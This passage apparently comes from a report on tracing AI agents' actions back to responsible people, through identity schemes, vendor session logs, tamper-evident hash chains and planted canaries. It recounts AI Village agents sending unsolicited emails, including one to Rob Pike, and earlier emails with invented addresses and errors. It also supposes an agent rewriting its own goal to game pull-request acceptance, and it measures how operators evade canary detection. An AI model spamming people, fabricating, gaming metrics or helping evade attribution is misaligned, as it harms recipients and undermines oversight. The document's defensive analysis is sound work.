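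Even a complete chain shows only that M. Kade permitted this kind of action. He may never have seen the eleven lines, and the chain would look the same if the agent had followed an instruction that a stranger planted in a file. Payment systems can establish more. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user's signed authorisation includes a hash of the transaction's contents. If M. Kade signed an approval for the exact commit, the maintainer would have much better evidence that he wanted it. But he would have to approve every commit, and his approval would prove little about what he had read if he started clicking "allow" by reflex, as NIST warns people do when they receive too many requests.

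### How many agents does M. Kade have?

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that a scheme might establish, thin and thick. Thin identity links an AI's act to a human principal, which roughly corresponds to operator responsibility. Thick identity determines which AI systems count as one continuing agent with stable, coherent goals. It differs from deployment origin, which doesn't depend on the agent's goals.

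Arbel and colleagues think thin identity, which ties an agent to a responsible human, isn't enough because the human may be bankrupt, abroad or dead, and even a careful operator can't supervise every decision. They want the law to be able to penalise agents directly, for example by seizing assets an agent needs for its goals. To show why the penalty has to reach the right agent, they imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame for whatever either does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, the law has to treat them as a unit and punish both.

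The distinction is useful even to someone who doesn't accept that AI agents should face penalties. If the maintainer bans M. Kade's agent from the project, somebody has to decide what the ban covers after the agent changes.

**The agent is copied.** If M. Kade runs seventeen copies of an agent, each with a credential linked to him, thin identity is simple because all seventeen lead to him. If he gives an eighteenth copy to a friend and she installs her own credentials, its acts should lead to her. If she keeps using his key, they wrongly lead to him. Under thick identity, the seventeen copies may well be a single agent if they work through one task list, while the friend's copy becomes a different agent once it pursues different goals. A scheme that gives every instance an ID would issue eighteen IDs whether or not the copies are separate agents, so the number of IDs doesn't show how many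 agents there are.

If the model is replaced, M. Kade remains responsible and the deployment is still the same. Whether the agent is the same in the thick sense depends on whether the new model pursues the same goals when given the same instructions. Ramil and colleagues treat an undisclosed replacement as tampering. The maintainer has a practical reason to agree, because six good fixes by the old model are weak evidence that the new one is competent.

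Suppose the agent edits its own instructions from "fix small bugs" to "get as many pull requests accepted as possible" and begins splitting each fix into several. The operator, key, model and instance ID all stay the same. A hash of the instruction file would change, but it would also change if the agent had only corrected a typo. Somebody would have to read the old and new instructions, or notice the odd pull requests, to judge whether it was still the same agent in the thick sense. M. Kade would remain the operator because he could have stopped the agent, though he never chose the new goal.

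Arbel and colleagues propose a legal entity called an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which identifiable humans own and AIs run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and each of its official acts would carry a digital certificate that leads to its owners. This link provides thin identity. Competition is supposed to produce thick identity. An AI manager that shared control with AIs pursuing other goals would risk losing the A-corp's money and computing power, so badly organised A-corps would eventually fail, and those that survived would act coherently.

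This is a prediction about a market that doesn't exist, and it assumes that AI managers can recognise which other AIs share their goals. The certificates would also work better for some acts than others. A bank can refuse a loan application that has no certificate, but someone who has already received an abusive email gains little from seeing that the agent that sent it has no certificate.

### Live systems and drafts in late 2026

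Companies can already identify their own agents. NIST says they can build on OAuth and SPIFFE, a standard for issuing cryptographic identities to running programs. Blycha and colleagues list Microsoft Entra Agent ID among the identity platforms for businesses. The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, has an authorisation specification based on OAuth 2.1. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes the permissions this specification standardises as coarse. Jadhav (2026) reports in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* that Nvidia launched a safety platform in September 2026 that combines controls on running agents with optional hardware monitoring.

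These systems can help M. Kade's employer find out which of its agents opened a pull request. The maintainer benefits only if the employer or the platform passes on the information. Ramil and colleagues note that SPIFFE identifies the running machine or software container, not the model.

Work on identifying strangers' agents is less advanced. NIST's main project began in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026). The paper limits the first phase to agents inside organisations and excludes external agents from untrusted sources. The maintainer would have to put mkade-dev in the excluded group. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In November the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*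 ("SI" stands for super intelligence), offered a summary of those responses and still listed the project as soliciting comments.

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains the widely used login standard OpenID Connect, published the paper by South and colleagues in October 2025. A group within the foundation later answered a NIST request for information (OpenID Foundation, *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security*, 2026). Neither document is a system a platform can install. A separate Internet-Draft, *OpenID Connect Agent Identity Claims for Autonomous AI Agents* (Sharif, 2026), would add fields for an agent's identity and owner to OpenID Connect's tokens. It has one author and expires in February 2027. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is working on credentials that tie an agent to its user, but NIST says this work is still in its early phases.

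The people drafting these standards haven't settled what to identify. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that participants at an IETF meeting in San Francisco discussed the difference between identifying a piece of software and identifying one running instance of it. In a separate session, participants discussed how to trace delegation between agents. US intelligence official Doug Cossa said in August that federal agencies had no unified system for identifying AI agents (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026).

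### Bad actors, anonymity and borrowed identities

The operators whom investigators most want to find can most easily avoid a voluntary scheme. Arbel and colleagues add that even well-meaning operators would rather not be traceable, because they could be liable if their agent caused an accident. Starting another copy of a model is also far easier than stealing a human identity or setting up a shell company.

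Supporters can reply that platforms have their own reasons to demand identification. Chan and colleagues mention a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by streaming machine-made music through fake accounts. If a platform gave identified agents more access, honest operators would have a reason to register, and unregistered agents would attract more scrutiny. This approach works only if an unregistered agent can't pass as a person. NIST warns that businesses may struggle to tell an agent from its user when the user has shared a password with it, so M. Kade's unregistered agent could log in as M. Kade.

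Compulsory identification would put more pressure on operators, but it would also expose people with good reasons to stay anonymous. Flanagan gives the example of someone whose agent looks for a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview they are keeping secret from their employer. If every service saw the same agent ID, the services could combine their records and learn far more than any one of them needs to know. Chan and colleagues warn that reduced anonymity could also discourage whistleblowing, expose people to harassment and help attackers choose which agents to target.

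Part of the answer is to let a platform verify that someone entitled to authorise kade-fix did so, without learning who it was. Flanagan stresses that whether an agent was properly authorised and who authorised it are separate questions. OpenID Connect can also give each service a different identifier for the same user, which makes it harder for services to compare records. But this would also stop investigators from noticing that one agent had attacked three platforms, which is one of the uses Chan and colleagues propose for agent IDs. A design has to trade privacy against traceability unless a trusted party keeps the list that connects the identifiers.

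Small developers have a different objection, which is the work of registering agents and renewing their certificates. A large company can employ people to do this, but a hobbyist may give up. Lawmakers could limit the duty to high-stakes uses such as finance and medicine, where Arbel and colleagues discuss licensing. Chan and colleagues agree that identity binding won't suit every application. But an exemption for low-stakes work would probably cover most open-source commits, including one that opens an unnoticed security hole in a library that banks use.

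Criminals can also use somebody else's identity. Theft is harder when permissions expire quickly and tokens are tied to keys, and in September NIST (2026) completed guidelines on protecting tokens. SpruceID, which sells identity software, recommends giving each agent a lasting identity but permissions that last for only one task, so that stolen permissions soon become useless. These measures don't stop people from renting out their agents. If M. Kade passes an identity check and then lets a stranger use his agent for fifty dollars a month, he will supply every key and approval the stranger needs. Investigators would find M. Kade, who could at least tell them who paid him. But finding him might achieve little if he had no money and lived beyond the reach of the victim's courts.

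Much of the dispute over anonymity depends on who can see the responsible person's name. Chan and colleagues' definition of identity binding doesn't require public disclosure. The public might learn only that a real person is responsible for the agent, while a trusted intermediary holds the name and releases it when there is a legitimate need. Internet providers already identify customers this way in criminal investigations. Chan and colleagues leave open who could request a name and under what conditions. If the rules are too lenient, an employer could identify a whistleblower, but strict rules could leave a victim waiting months for a court order. The intermediary's database would also be a target for theft.

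Some requests don't require the responsible person's name. If mkade-dev's agent is sending the same faulty fix to forty repositories, the maintainer mostly needs it to stop. The intermediary could forward a request to stop it to M. Kade within minutes, and suspend the agent's credentials if he didn't answer, without telling anyone who he is.

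## Session logs kept by platforms and operators

A session log, the dated record of a single run, can show what M. Kade's agent did on the day of the leap-year commit. An identity scheme may lead the maintainer to Kade without showing this.

### Matching an artifact to one run

Suppose M. Kade hands over a log from a Tuesday. At 14:02:11 the model's output contains a command to commit the eleven-line fix, with the same message that the maintainer sees on GitHub. Git's reply, logged a second later, includes the first seven characters of the new commit's ID. At 14:02:20 another command pushes the commit with mkade-dev's credentials, and GitHub's record of the push has the same time.

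The commit ID is the most specific of these links. An unrelated commit's ID has about a one in 268 million chance of starting with the same seven characters. The message and the time are weaker evidence, because many commits share a message like "Fix typo" and many sessions may be running at the same moment.

A model may draft an email that nobody sends, or make a commit that never leaves the operator's machine. An investigator therefore needs the tool call that sent the email or pushed the commit, and preferably the reply confirming that it worked.

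However, commit IDs aren't secret. M. Kade could copy one from GitHub into a log he made up the next day, so a match is only as reliable as the log.

### The email to Rob Pike

On Christmas Day 2025, Rob Pike, co-creator of the programming language Go and the text encoding UTF-8, received an email thanking him for his work. It came from claude-opus-4.5@agentvillage.org, under the name "Claude Opus 4.5 Model". The email ended with the name and web address of a project called AI Village and a notice that the reader was dealing with an AI system. Pike posted the email on Bluesky with a furious reply.

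In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) traced the message to AI Village. This project, built by the nonprofit Sage, gives a group of agents computers, a group chat and a shared goal, and publishes what they do. The project's page for that week, AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), includes the instruction the agents received on 22 December. They were to do as many acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week, for a variety of people, and to get confirmation that each one was appreciated.

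Willison couldn't easily find the email in the site's replay tool, but he noticed that the page loaded what looked like full transcripts in the background. He saved everything the page loaded and found Pike's name in the files. Then he had Claude Code copy the exact entries about Pike into a new file and write a script to convert them into readable text. Claude Code selected the entries, but their wording comes from the transcripts.

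| Time on 25 December (UTC) | What the agent reported |
|---|---|
| 18:37:38 | It had found Pike's address and typed it into the "To" field |
| 18:39:29 | It had typed the subject, but no body |
| 18:42:26 | It had typed six paragraphs but had not clicked "Send", and the Sent folder still held 58 emails |
| 18:43:34 | Gmail had confirmed sending, and the Sent folder held 59 emails, the newest marked 10:43 AM |

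The agent got the email address from a commit to the Go project. Adding ".patch" to a commit's URL on GitHub displays the author's email address.

The entries are notes that the agent wrote between short working sessions. According to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an agent in the village takes one action at a time, such as a click, and after 40 actions has to decide what to add to its memory. That is probably why the agent took several sessions to send one email.

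### Why the match is convincing

The subject line in the transcript is identical to the one in Pike's screenshot. The times also agree to the minute. The agent's mailbox showed 10:43 AM, which is 18:43 UTC on the US west coast. Pike's inbox showed 5:43 AM, which is 18:43 UTC in a time zone eleven hours ahead of UTC, such as Sydney's in summer. The sender's address belongs to the project, and the Sent folder's count rose by one after the agent clicked "Send".

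Pike's copy of the email is especially valuable because it shows that the email arrived, and AI Village didn't control his inbox. Willison quotes an earlier report by the project that its Claude agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most contained factual errors or inventions, and the agents had made up most of the addresses. Such an agent's own note reporting success is therefore weak evidence that anyone received an email.

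The rest still depends on Sage having published accurate transcripts. A person at Sage could have typed the email in the agent's account and added four notes to the files before Willison downloaded them. This is unlikely, since he published his findings the day after Christmas and the transcripts embarrassed the project. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, also acknowledged the emails and said the team had told the agents to stop sending unsolicited ones. But no outsider had an earlier copy to compare with Willison's.

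Identifying the model also depends on trusting what Sage says. The email and the notes would look much the same if Sage had connected a different model to an account named after Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's records could show which model was used, if they still contained the session.

A summary is a poor substitute for the transcripts. The AI Digest page includes a summary of the week by another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a warning that it may contain inaccuracies. The summary lists a complaint from Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, at 18:10 on Christmas Day. In the transcript, the agent emailed him at 10:28 AM Pacific time (18:28 UTC). If the summary's times are in UTC, it places his complaint before the email.

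### Readers who blamed Anthropic

Willison reports that some readers were outraged that Anthropic would email people in this way, although Anthropic had no part in running the experiment. They saw "Claude" in the sender's name and assumed the model's vendor was the operator. The domain and the last lines of the email pointed to AI Village, but many people judge an email by the sender's name. Willison calls crediting the emails to the model a bad design choice.

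In a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the agent Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoids the problem by beginning with the names of its model, the project and AI Digest, the organisation running it. A reader with a complaint would know whom to contact, although this is still only a label. If Pike had complained to Anthropic, the company could at most have traced the session to Sage's account, whereas Sage changed the agents' instructions.

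### Copilot's link from commit to log

Willison had to search for the right transcript, but commits by GitHub Copilot's cloud agent now link directly to the logs of the sessions that made them. GitHub began adding the link in March 2026, in a trailer called Agent-Logs-Url. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* describes it as a permanent link for use in code review and later audits.

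The log includes Copilot's reasoning and the tools it used, and anyone who can view a shared session can also read the prompts, responses and file changes. GitHub says cloud sessions are shared by default with everyone who has access to the repository. For a public project like the date library, that should include the maintainer. If M. Kade instead developed the fix in a private repository and published the commit elsewhere, the maintainer would see the link but be unable to open it.

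Users can archive a cloud session, which removes it from their list, but they can't delete it. GitHub's documentation doesn't say whether or when the log expires. The "permanent" link may therefore outlast the log, so an investigator should save a copy of the log.

Because the trailer is text, M. Kade could paste a genuine link from one of Copilot's commits into his own commit. The maintainer can catch this by opening the log and checking whether it contains M. Kade's commit. GitHub stores the log, so M. Kade can't edit it to match. A valid Copilot signature would also show that nobody had changed the trailer since GitHub signed the commit.

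Reading the log can also correct a false impression from the co-author line, which names the person who started the task. GitHub lets other users send Copilot instructions during the same session, so if a colleague told the agent to remove the check on user input, the commit would still list M. Kade as co-author.

Copilot also runs in code editors and terminals on users' own machines. Those sessions are private by default, and users can delete them. The maintainer could therefore find a full log for one commit written with Copilot and none for another.

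### What vendors keep

Most agents' commits have no link to a log, so an investigator has to ask whoever kept one. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of activity on its programming interface (API) for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and these may contain prompts and responses. Customers can apply for "zero data retention", which keeps that content out of the logs. OpenAI also stores the data that agents it hosts need to continue their work, and keeps it until the customer deletes it.

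Two Anthropic pages give different default retention periods for its API. *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives a limit of 30 days for inputs and outputs. *API and data retention* states that the company doesn't keep conversation content by default, except for its "Covered Models", which require 30-day retention. These are its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2. If Anthropic's automated safety systems flag a session, the company can keep it for up to two years, even when the customer has zero data retention.

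The model's vendor doesn't always hold the data. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that when a customer uses a Covered Model through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the record stays with Amazon or Google. An investigator who knows only that the agent ran on Claude may therefore ask the wrong company first.

Retention also depends heavily on the type of account. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Data policies* set a retention period of five years for consumers who let the company use their data to improve its models, and 30 days for those who didn't. This privacy setting would therefore determine whether a record of a consumer's Claude Code session existed a year later. Claude Code could also store sessions on the user's machine for up to 30 days.

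### What code hosts, mail providers and operators keep

GitHub's enterprise service gives companies an audit log covering the last 180 days. According to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, each entry for an agent includes the action, the person who initiated it and, if it came from an agent session, that session's identifier. M. Kade's employer could use the identifier to connect a pull request to one run. But GitHub notes that the log leaves out prompts people send to Copilot on their own machines.

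Since July 2026, some of these companies have been able to collect the missing prompts, responses and tool calls. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) describes two ways to do so. A company can have GitHub send the data continuously to the company's own storage, or it can request data from the last 48 hours. A company that hasn't set up continuous delivery has two days to notice a problem and request the data.

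Organisations that use Google's paid mail service can consult a log of Gmail events for six months. Their administrators can't delete events or change the period, according to Google's *Data retention and lag times*, but they can export Gmail data and keep the copy indefinitely, as Google explains elsewhere. AI Village's agents had accounts with this service, so Google should have had a separate record of the email to Pike.

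The operator's log could contain more than any of these, but outsiders can't count on having access to it. Sage published its transcripts, whereas M. Kade might keep no log, or delete it when his disk fills up.

Suppose fifty days pass before anyone notices the security hole in M. Kade's seventh commit.

| Record | Kept for | Available after fifty days? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days by default | No, unless an exception applies |
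| Anthropic's records for Covered Models | 30 days | No, unless flagged or under a legal hold |
| Copilot prompts and responses on request | 48 hours | No, unless the company saved them |
| Copilot's cloud session log | No stated limit | Probably |
| GitHub's enterprise audit log | 180 days | Yes, for another 130 days |
| Gmail log events | 6 months | Yes, for about four more months |
| The operator's session log | The operator's choice | Depends on M. Kade |

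The records most likely to show whether a model wrote the code probably don't last as long as the others, which mostly show which account acted and when.

The European Union's AI Act will require some operators to keep logs. High-risk systems must log automatically from 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products must do so from August 2028. An agent that fixes bugs in date libraries is unlikely to count as high-risk.

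### How an outsider gets access

The quickest way to get a session log is to ask the operator, who can release it without anyone's permission. An operator who expects blame may refuse, or release only the parts that help their case.

The maintainer can also report the commit to the platform or the vendor. The company may then check its own records, but it has good reason not to give a stranger a customer's private prompts, so the maintainer might learn only that the company had suspended the account. Reporting early is still worthwhile because both vendors' policies let them keep data longer in some cases. OpenAI can do so when reasonably necessary to protect others from harm, and Anthropic can do so when it needs the data to enforce its usage policy.

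Legal process can force disclosure, but it takes time. GitHub's *Guidelines for Legal Requests of User Data* require a court order or search warrant for logs of network addresses. GitHub tells the user about a request unless the law or a court forbids it, so M. Kade might learn of the investigation and delete his own log. GitLab's *Guidelines for Law Enforcement Requests* require a search warrant for the contents of a private repository.

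GitHub also sends police from outside the United States to the US Department of Justice, which checks their government's request against US law before serving GitHub with an order. A log that a vendor keeps for 30 days could easily expire in the meantime.

A request also has to be specific. GitLab may object to one that lacks sufficient identifiers or affects a large number of users. It could probably object on both grounds to a request for data on everyone who used an agent in a given week. An account name, a commit ID and a time would give the company something to search for.

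### Making later changes visible

Whoever hands over a log often has an interest in what it shows. M. Kade, for example, would look better if the log showed that the agent removed the check because of a stranger's hidden instruction rather than one from him.

Logs can also be incomplete without any dishonesty. Google warns that its logs may, in rare cases, miss an event. GitHub trims records over 1 MB when it sends them to companies, though it marks the ones it has trimmed. An instruction that doesn't appear in a trimmed record may have been in the part GitHub cut.

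Software can make later edits detectable with a hash chain. It hashes the first entry, then includes the result when it hashes the second, and continues in the same way:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ followed by entryₙ)

Suppose M. Kade's log has four entries: his instruction, the agent's commit command, Git's output and the push. He later changes the instruction from "remove the input check" to "fix small bugs". This changes h₁, and therefore h₂, h₃ and h₄. Anyone who saved the original h₄ can recompute the chain and see that the new h₄ doesn't match.

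If nobody else saved h₄, M. Kade can recompute all four hashes and present a consistent false log. He can also remove the fourth entry and claim that the log always ended at h₃. A chain that stays on his computer therefore offers outsiders little protection.

He can fix this by sending h₄ to an outside timestamping service, which signs it together with the current time and doesn't need to see the log. After that, if he changes any of the four entries, the log will no longer match the signed hash. But if he doesn't send the hash until midnight, he could have edited the log that afternoon or evening.

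M. Kade could also get timestamps for two different logs and later show only the one that suits him. A transparency service makes this harder by keeping a list that others can inspect. The IETF published a standard design for such services in June 2026, called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT). Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, compare registration to having a document notarised:

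1. The operator signs a statement, which could be a session log or its hash.
2. The service checks the statement against its registration rules.
3. The service adds the statement to a list that only ever grows.
4. The operator receives a receipt, in which the service signs a proof that the statement is on the list.

Anyone who has the service's public key can check the receipt, even offline. In a common design called a Merkle tree, the service hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. It can then prove that an entry is one of a million by supplying about twenty hashes. Auditors check that the service shows everyone the same list, because a dishonest service could otherwise show M. Kade's statement to one person and hide it from another.

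### Whether the record was true when written

None of this checks whether what the operator wrote is true. If M. Kade removes the input check himself, records the removal as the agent's work and registers the log within a second, he gets a valid receipt for a false record. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that transparency doesn't prevent dishonest issuers, though it makes them easier to hold accountable. M. Kade, for example, couldn't later deny having signed that version.

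SCITT's main examples, such as build records and vulnerability reports, come from software supply chains. *Agent Accountability* (Mih, Sato and colleagues, 2026), an Internet-Draft that expires in February 2027, applies SCITT to agents. It separates four questions: whether the agent had permission, which human authorised the action, what the agent did, and whether the software around it enforced the rules. A different organisation can answer each question, and a shared hash of the action links the answers.

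A common hash function produces 32 bytes, usually written as 64 characters. If one program includes the bytes in a further hash and another includes the characters, the results differ, and two genuine records of the same commit appear unrelated. The draft requires every format to specify exactly which bytes it uses.

Mih and colleagues state that registration doesn't show that the operator recorded every action, and doesn't rule out a contradictory record somewhere else. M. Kade could use one service to register a log that attributes an action to the agent, and a second service to register a log that attributes the same action to a thief. An auditor who checked only the first service would find nothing wrong.

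Special hardware could make it harder to write a false log. The draft describes a design in which a security chip called a TPM signs a measurement of the running software together with a hash of the agent's action, so that an outsider could check that a known program had produced the record. The tests so far have used a simulated chip, and the draft states that they don't establish a hardware guarantee. The program might also have nothing to record if M. Kade made the commit from a second terminal.

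Records kept by other parties are a better test of whether an entry is true. If Sage had invented the notes about Pike, the notes would have had to match his inbox, van Rossum's inbox and Google's log of Gmail events. Sage's administrators couldn't have deleted anything from Google's log, but they would have lost access to the relevant entry there around the end of June 2026. If they exported it before then, they could have edited the exported copy.

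## Planted markers that vendors can find in their logs

The maintainer of the date library doesn't know which vendor to ask or which session log the vendor should look for. Chocron and colleagues get around this with a canary, which is distinctive content that an authorised party places where the agent will read it. The agent's software passes what the agent reads to the model, so the canary appears in the vendor's log beside the account that made the call.

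A canary contains no instructions, so it works even if the agent ignores it. Unlike a watermark, which marks a model's output, it marks the input.

### From a reply to an account

Suppose mkade-dev starts posting abusive replies whenever the maintainer closes one of its pull requests. The protocol involves the agent, its operator, the vendor, the victim (here the maintainer), and an authority that investigates for the victim. The authority, which could be a police force or a company, has registered with the vendor in advance.

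1. The authority picks a canary, say the invented reference number LX-4471-QD, gets it into text that the agent is about to read, and notes the time. The maintainer could include it in a reply posted at 15:20.
2. The authority sends the canary and the time to every vendor that takes part, because it doesn't know which of them hosts the model.
3. Each vendor searches the sessions that were active around 15:20.
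4. A vendor that finds a match can deal with the account itself, for instance by warning the operator. It can also give the account's details to the authority if the law allows this.

Knowing the time lets the vendor search only a small part of its archive. Chocron and colleagues timed the search on up to 13,000 documents. Comparing tokens took about half as long as comparing characters, and they expect vendors to store the text as tokens already. A large vendor has far more traffic, but it can split the work across machines.

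If the authority can't write to the agent, it may have to guess where the agent will go next and plant files containing canaries there. This is fairly easy if the agent keeps returning to one victim or works through repositories in alphabetical order, but harder if the authority knows only what kind of target the agent prefers. Each file also needs an alarm that records when the agent reads it, or the vendor won't know which minutes of its logs to search.

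The security company Thinkst already sells decoys for catching intruders, and its *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) announces an update aimed at AI agents. These decoys alert the defender, but nobody searches a vendor's logs afterward. Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that their own tests don't fully cover canaries planted ahead of an agent.

### Exact text or a recognisable style

Chocron and colleagues define a lexical canary as a sequence of tokens, such as LX-4471-QD, that the authority inserts verbatim and the vendor finds by exact match. A semantic canary is a pattern of meaning, such as a style, a concept or a structure, that the vendor finds with a classifier. For example, the maintainer's reply might be unusually formal or ask several rhetorical questions.

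In the first version of the paper, the search for exact text found nearly all lexical canaries in unaltered conversations, with hardly any false matches. Chocron and colleagues expect most near-term harm from agents to be unintentional, and a careless operator has no reason to filter what the agent reads. If they are right, a random string would be enough in most cases.

An operator who expects an investigation could have a program reword incoming text before it reaches the model. Exact strings often don't survive this. Their survival rate is about 20% in the first version's main text but around 60% in its appendix. A semantic canary is more likely to survive, because a rewording that keeps the meaning tends to keep the pattern too. But semantic canaries also produce more false matches, because many innocent people write formally and ask rhetorical questions.

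Either kind can be "utility-bearing", which means removing it would make the agent worse at its task. For instance, an agent exploring a computer network needs to see file names, so if the authority uses a file name as the canary, the operator can't simply delete everything that looks like a file name.

### Matching m of k

A single stylistic canary is too common to identify a session. The authority therefore draws k canaries at random from a longer list of n and keeps its choice secret from the operator. The vendor counts how many of the k appear in each session in the time window, and a session matches if it contains at least m of them. Raising m reduces false matches but also excludes more true ones. Raising k while keeping m fixed allows more canaries to go missing before the search fails.

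Suppose the operator knows the whole list and removes r of its n items from everything the agent reads. He doesn't know which ones the authority planted, and he escapes only if he removes more than k − m of those. If X is the number of planted canaries he hits, then

P(X = x) = C(k, x) × C(n − k, r − x) / C(n, r)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

In an example from the first version, the list has 50 items, the authority plants 25 of them, and the vendor must find at least 18 of those in its logs. An operator who removes eight items escapes only if all eight were planted. The chance of that is about 0.2% by the formula (the paper's figure of 0.38% appears to come from an approximation). If he removes 20 items, he escapes as long as at least eight were planted, which happens about 93% of the time. The secret draw alone therefore defeats only light filtering. Against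 heavy filtering, the protocol relies on the filtering itself to spoil the agent's work.

The formula also assumes that the vendor recognises every canary that survives. *Canary-Based Attribution of AI Agents under Paraphrasing Attacks*, a small follow-up experiment, used a crude keyword detector on 200 synthetic chats that a program had reworded. The detector found 47.5% of the chats when it had to match both of two planted canaries, 78.5% when it had to match at least two of three, and only 32% when it had to match all three. None of 200 unmarked chats matched when the detector required at least two canaries, though with so few chats the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

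### Tests on conversations, web pages and hacking exercises

Chocron and colleagues tested three kinds of agent, and later revised the paper with new experiments.

For conversations, Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, wrote twelve-message chats based on scenarios ranging from customer support to romance scams. The same model worked the semantic canaries, which are habits of speech, into the user's messages. The revised version compares 180,000 chats with canaries to 180,000 without.

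For web agents, the first version used a model to rewrite 10,000 English pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, so that they included the canaries. Many web agents clean up a page before the model reads it, which can remove a canary even when nobody is trying to evade it. Canaries in hidden parts of the page often disappeared, while those in visible text survived at least 60% of the time under every clean-up method tested.

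The third kind of agent had to break into fifteen purpose-built websites and find a secret code, called a flag, in each. It ran on Qwen 3.5-9B with sixteen tools. This test was the most realistic because the agent chose its own actions instead of processing a fixed text.

With five semantic canaries, recall was between 96.4% and 96.9% in all three settings. The false-positive rate was 1.5% for conversations, 10.6% for web pages and 3.6% for the hacking exercises.

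The web result is much worse than in the first version, which found no false matches among about 7,000 pages when it required two or more canaries. The first version's web canaries were layouts, such as a page with countdown banners and scarcity warnings. The revised version uses 28 categories of site, including small local businesses, nonprofits and photo galleries. A real nonprofit may well have a photo gallery, so several of these categories can occur together without anyone planting them, which may explain much of the difference.

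The recall figure for the hacking exercises comes from only 28 marked sessions with five canaries, so one more miss would lower it by 3.6 percentage points. The false-positive rate comes from 150 unmarked sessions, and the true rate could be twice as high. Chocron and colleagues also say they chose the detector's sensitivity after seeing how each setting performed, which tends to make the result look better.

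Another weakness is that a model wrote all the conversations. Real customers change the subject, paste in whole documents and write in several languages. Nobody knows how often their sessions would match by accident.

The tests also lack unmarked controls of the same length as the marked texts. Adding canaries can lengthen a text, and a longer text gives the detector more chances to find a pattern, so part of the measured difference may come from length. In the first version, longer texts required a higher threshold. With twenty canaries planted in twelve-message chats, the vendor could hold false matches to about 1% by requiring seven, and it still found nearly every marked chat. In forty-message forum threads, it had to require about thirteen, and recall fell to 73%. An agent that works through dozens of files in one session sends its vendor far more text than a forum thread contains.

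### What evasion costs the agent

An operator can reduce the share of marked sessions that the vendor finds by altering the text the agent reads, and can reduce it further with the list of possible canaries. In the hacking exercises, with seven canaries planted and five required for a match, the vendor found every marked session when nobody interfered, 96.9% when the operator's software rewrote the text without the list, and 84.4% when the software had the list.

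Conversations were more vulnerable. With nine canaries planted, a well-informed operator reduced recall to 92% if the vendor required two to match, and to 47% if it required four.

There is strong evidence that trying to evade exact-text markers makes the agent less effective. When software tried to strip lexical canaries from everything the hacking agent read, the agent's successes fell from 23 of 45 attempts to 4. Between 50% and 77% of the canaries still got through, depending on where they were, so an operator who tries this may still be caught.

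It is much less clear how much evading semantic canaries reduces an agent's success. The hacking agent succeeded in 46% of sessions without canaries. With five canaries, it succeeded in 21% without evasion and 25% with the best-informed evasion. Chocron and colleagues attribute this odd result to the small number of sessions. Success rates fell in the expected order for three, six and seven canaries, but differences of this size between runs make the size of evasion's effect hard to estimate. Evasion could also reduce success less as models improve, since a more capable program should do less damage to the text it rewrites.

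### False matches among 50,000 sessions

Suppose 50,000 sessions were active at a vendor around 15:20, and one of them belonged to mkade-dev's agent.

| Test setting | False-positive rate | Innocent sessions that match |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, five canaries | 1.5% | 750 |
| Hacking exercise, five canaries | 3.6% | 1,800 |
| Web pages, five canaries | 10.6% | 5,300 |
| Conversation, nine canaries, six required | 0.20% | 100 |

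With five canaries in a conversation, the search would probably find the right session, but it would also match 750 strangers' sessions, so any one match has about a 0.13% chance of being M. Kade's. The stricter setting in the last row cuts the false matches to 100, but its recall is 79%, so about one search in five would return only innocent sessions. It is also easier to evade. A well-informed operator cut recall to 47% when the vendor required four of nine canaries, and requiring six can only lower it.

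Chocron and colleagues intend the vendor to rank the sessions by how well they match and give a short list to people who handle abuse reports, rather than act on every match. Those people could look for other links, such as a tool call that posted to the date library. Such a link would easily confirm M. Kade's session, but employees might first have to open many other customers' private sessions.

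The ranking will also have a top entry even if the agent's model runs at a different vendor. In that case all 750 matches are false, but the top one might still look convincing.

### A second injection

The authority could repeat the test by having the maintainer post another reply an hour later, with five newly drawn canaries. The vendor would keep only the accounts that match both times. If the errors in the two searches are independent, about 11 innocent accounts would remain (50,000 × 0.015²), assuming one session per account and the same 50,000 accounts in both windows, and the chance of finding the right account both times would be about 93%.

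| Searches | Innocent accounts left | Chance that the right one matches every time |
|---|---|---|
| One, five canaries | 750 | 96–97% |
| Two, five canaries | 11 | 93% |
| Three, five canaries | 0.2 | 90% |
| Two, nine canaries with six required | 0.2 | 62% |

On these assumptions, three searches at the lenient setting are better than two at the strict one, because they leave the same number of innocent accounts and are far less likely to miss the right account.

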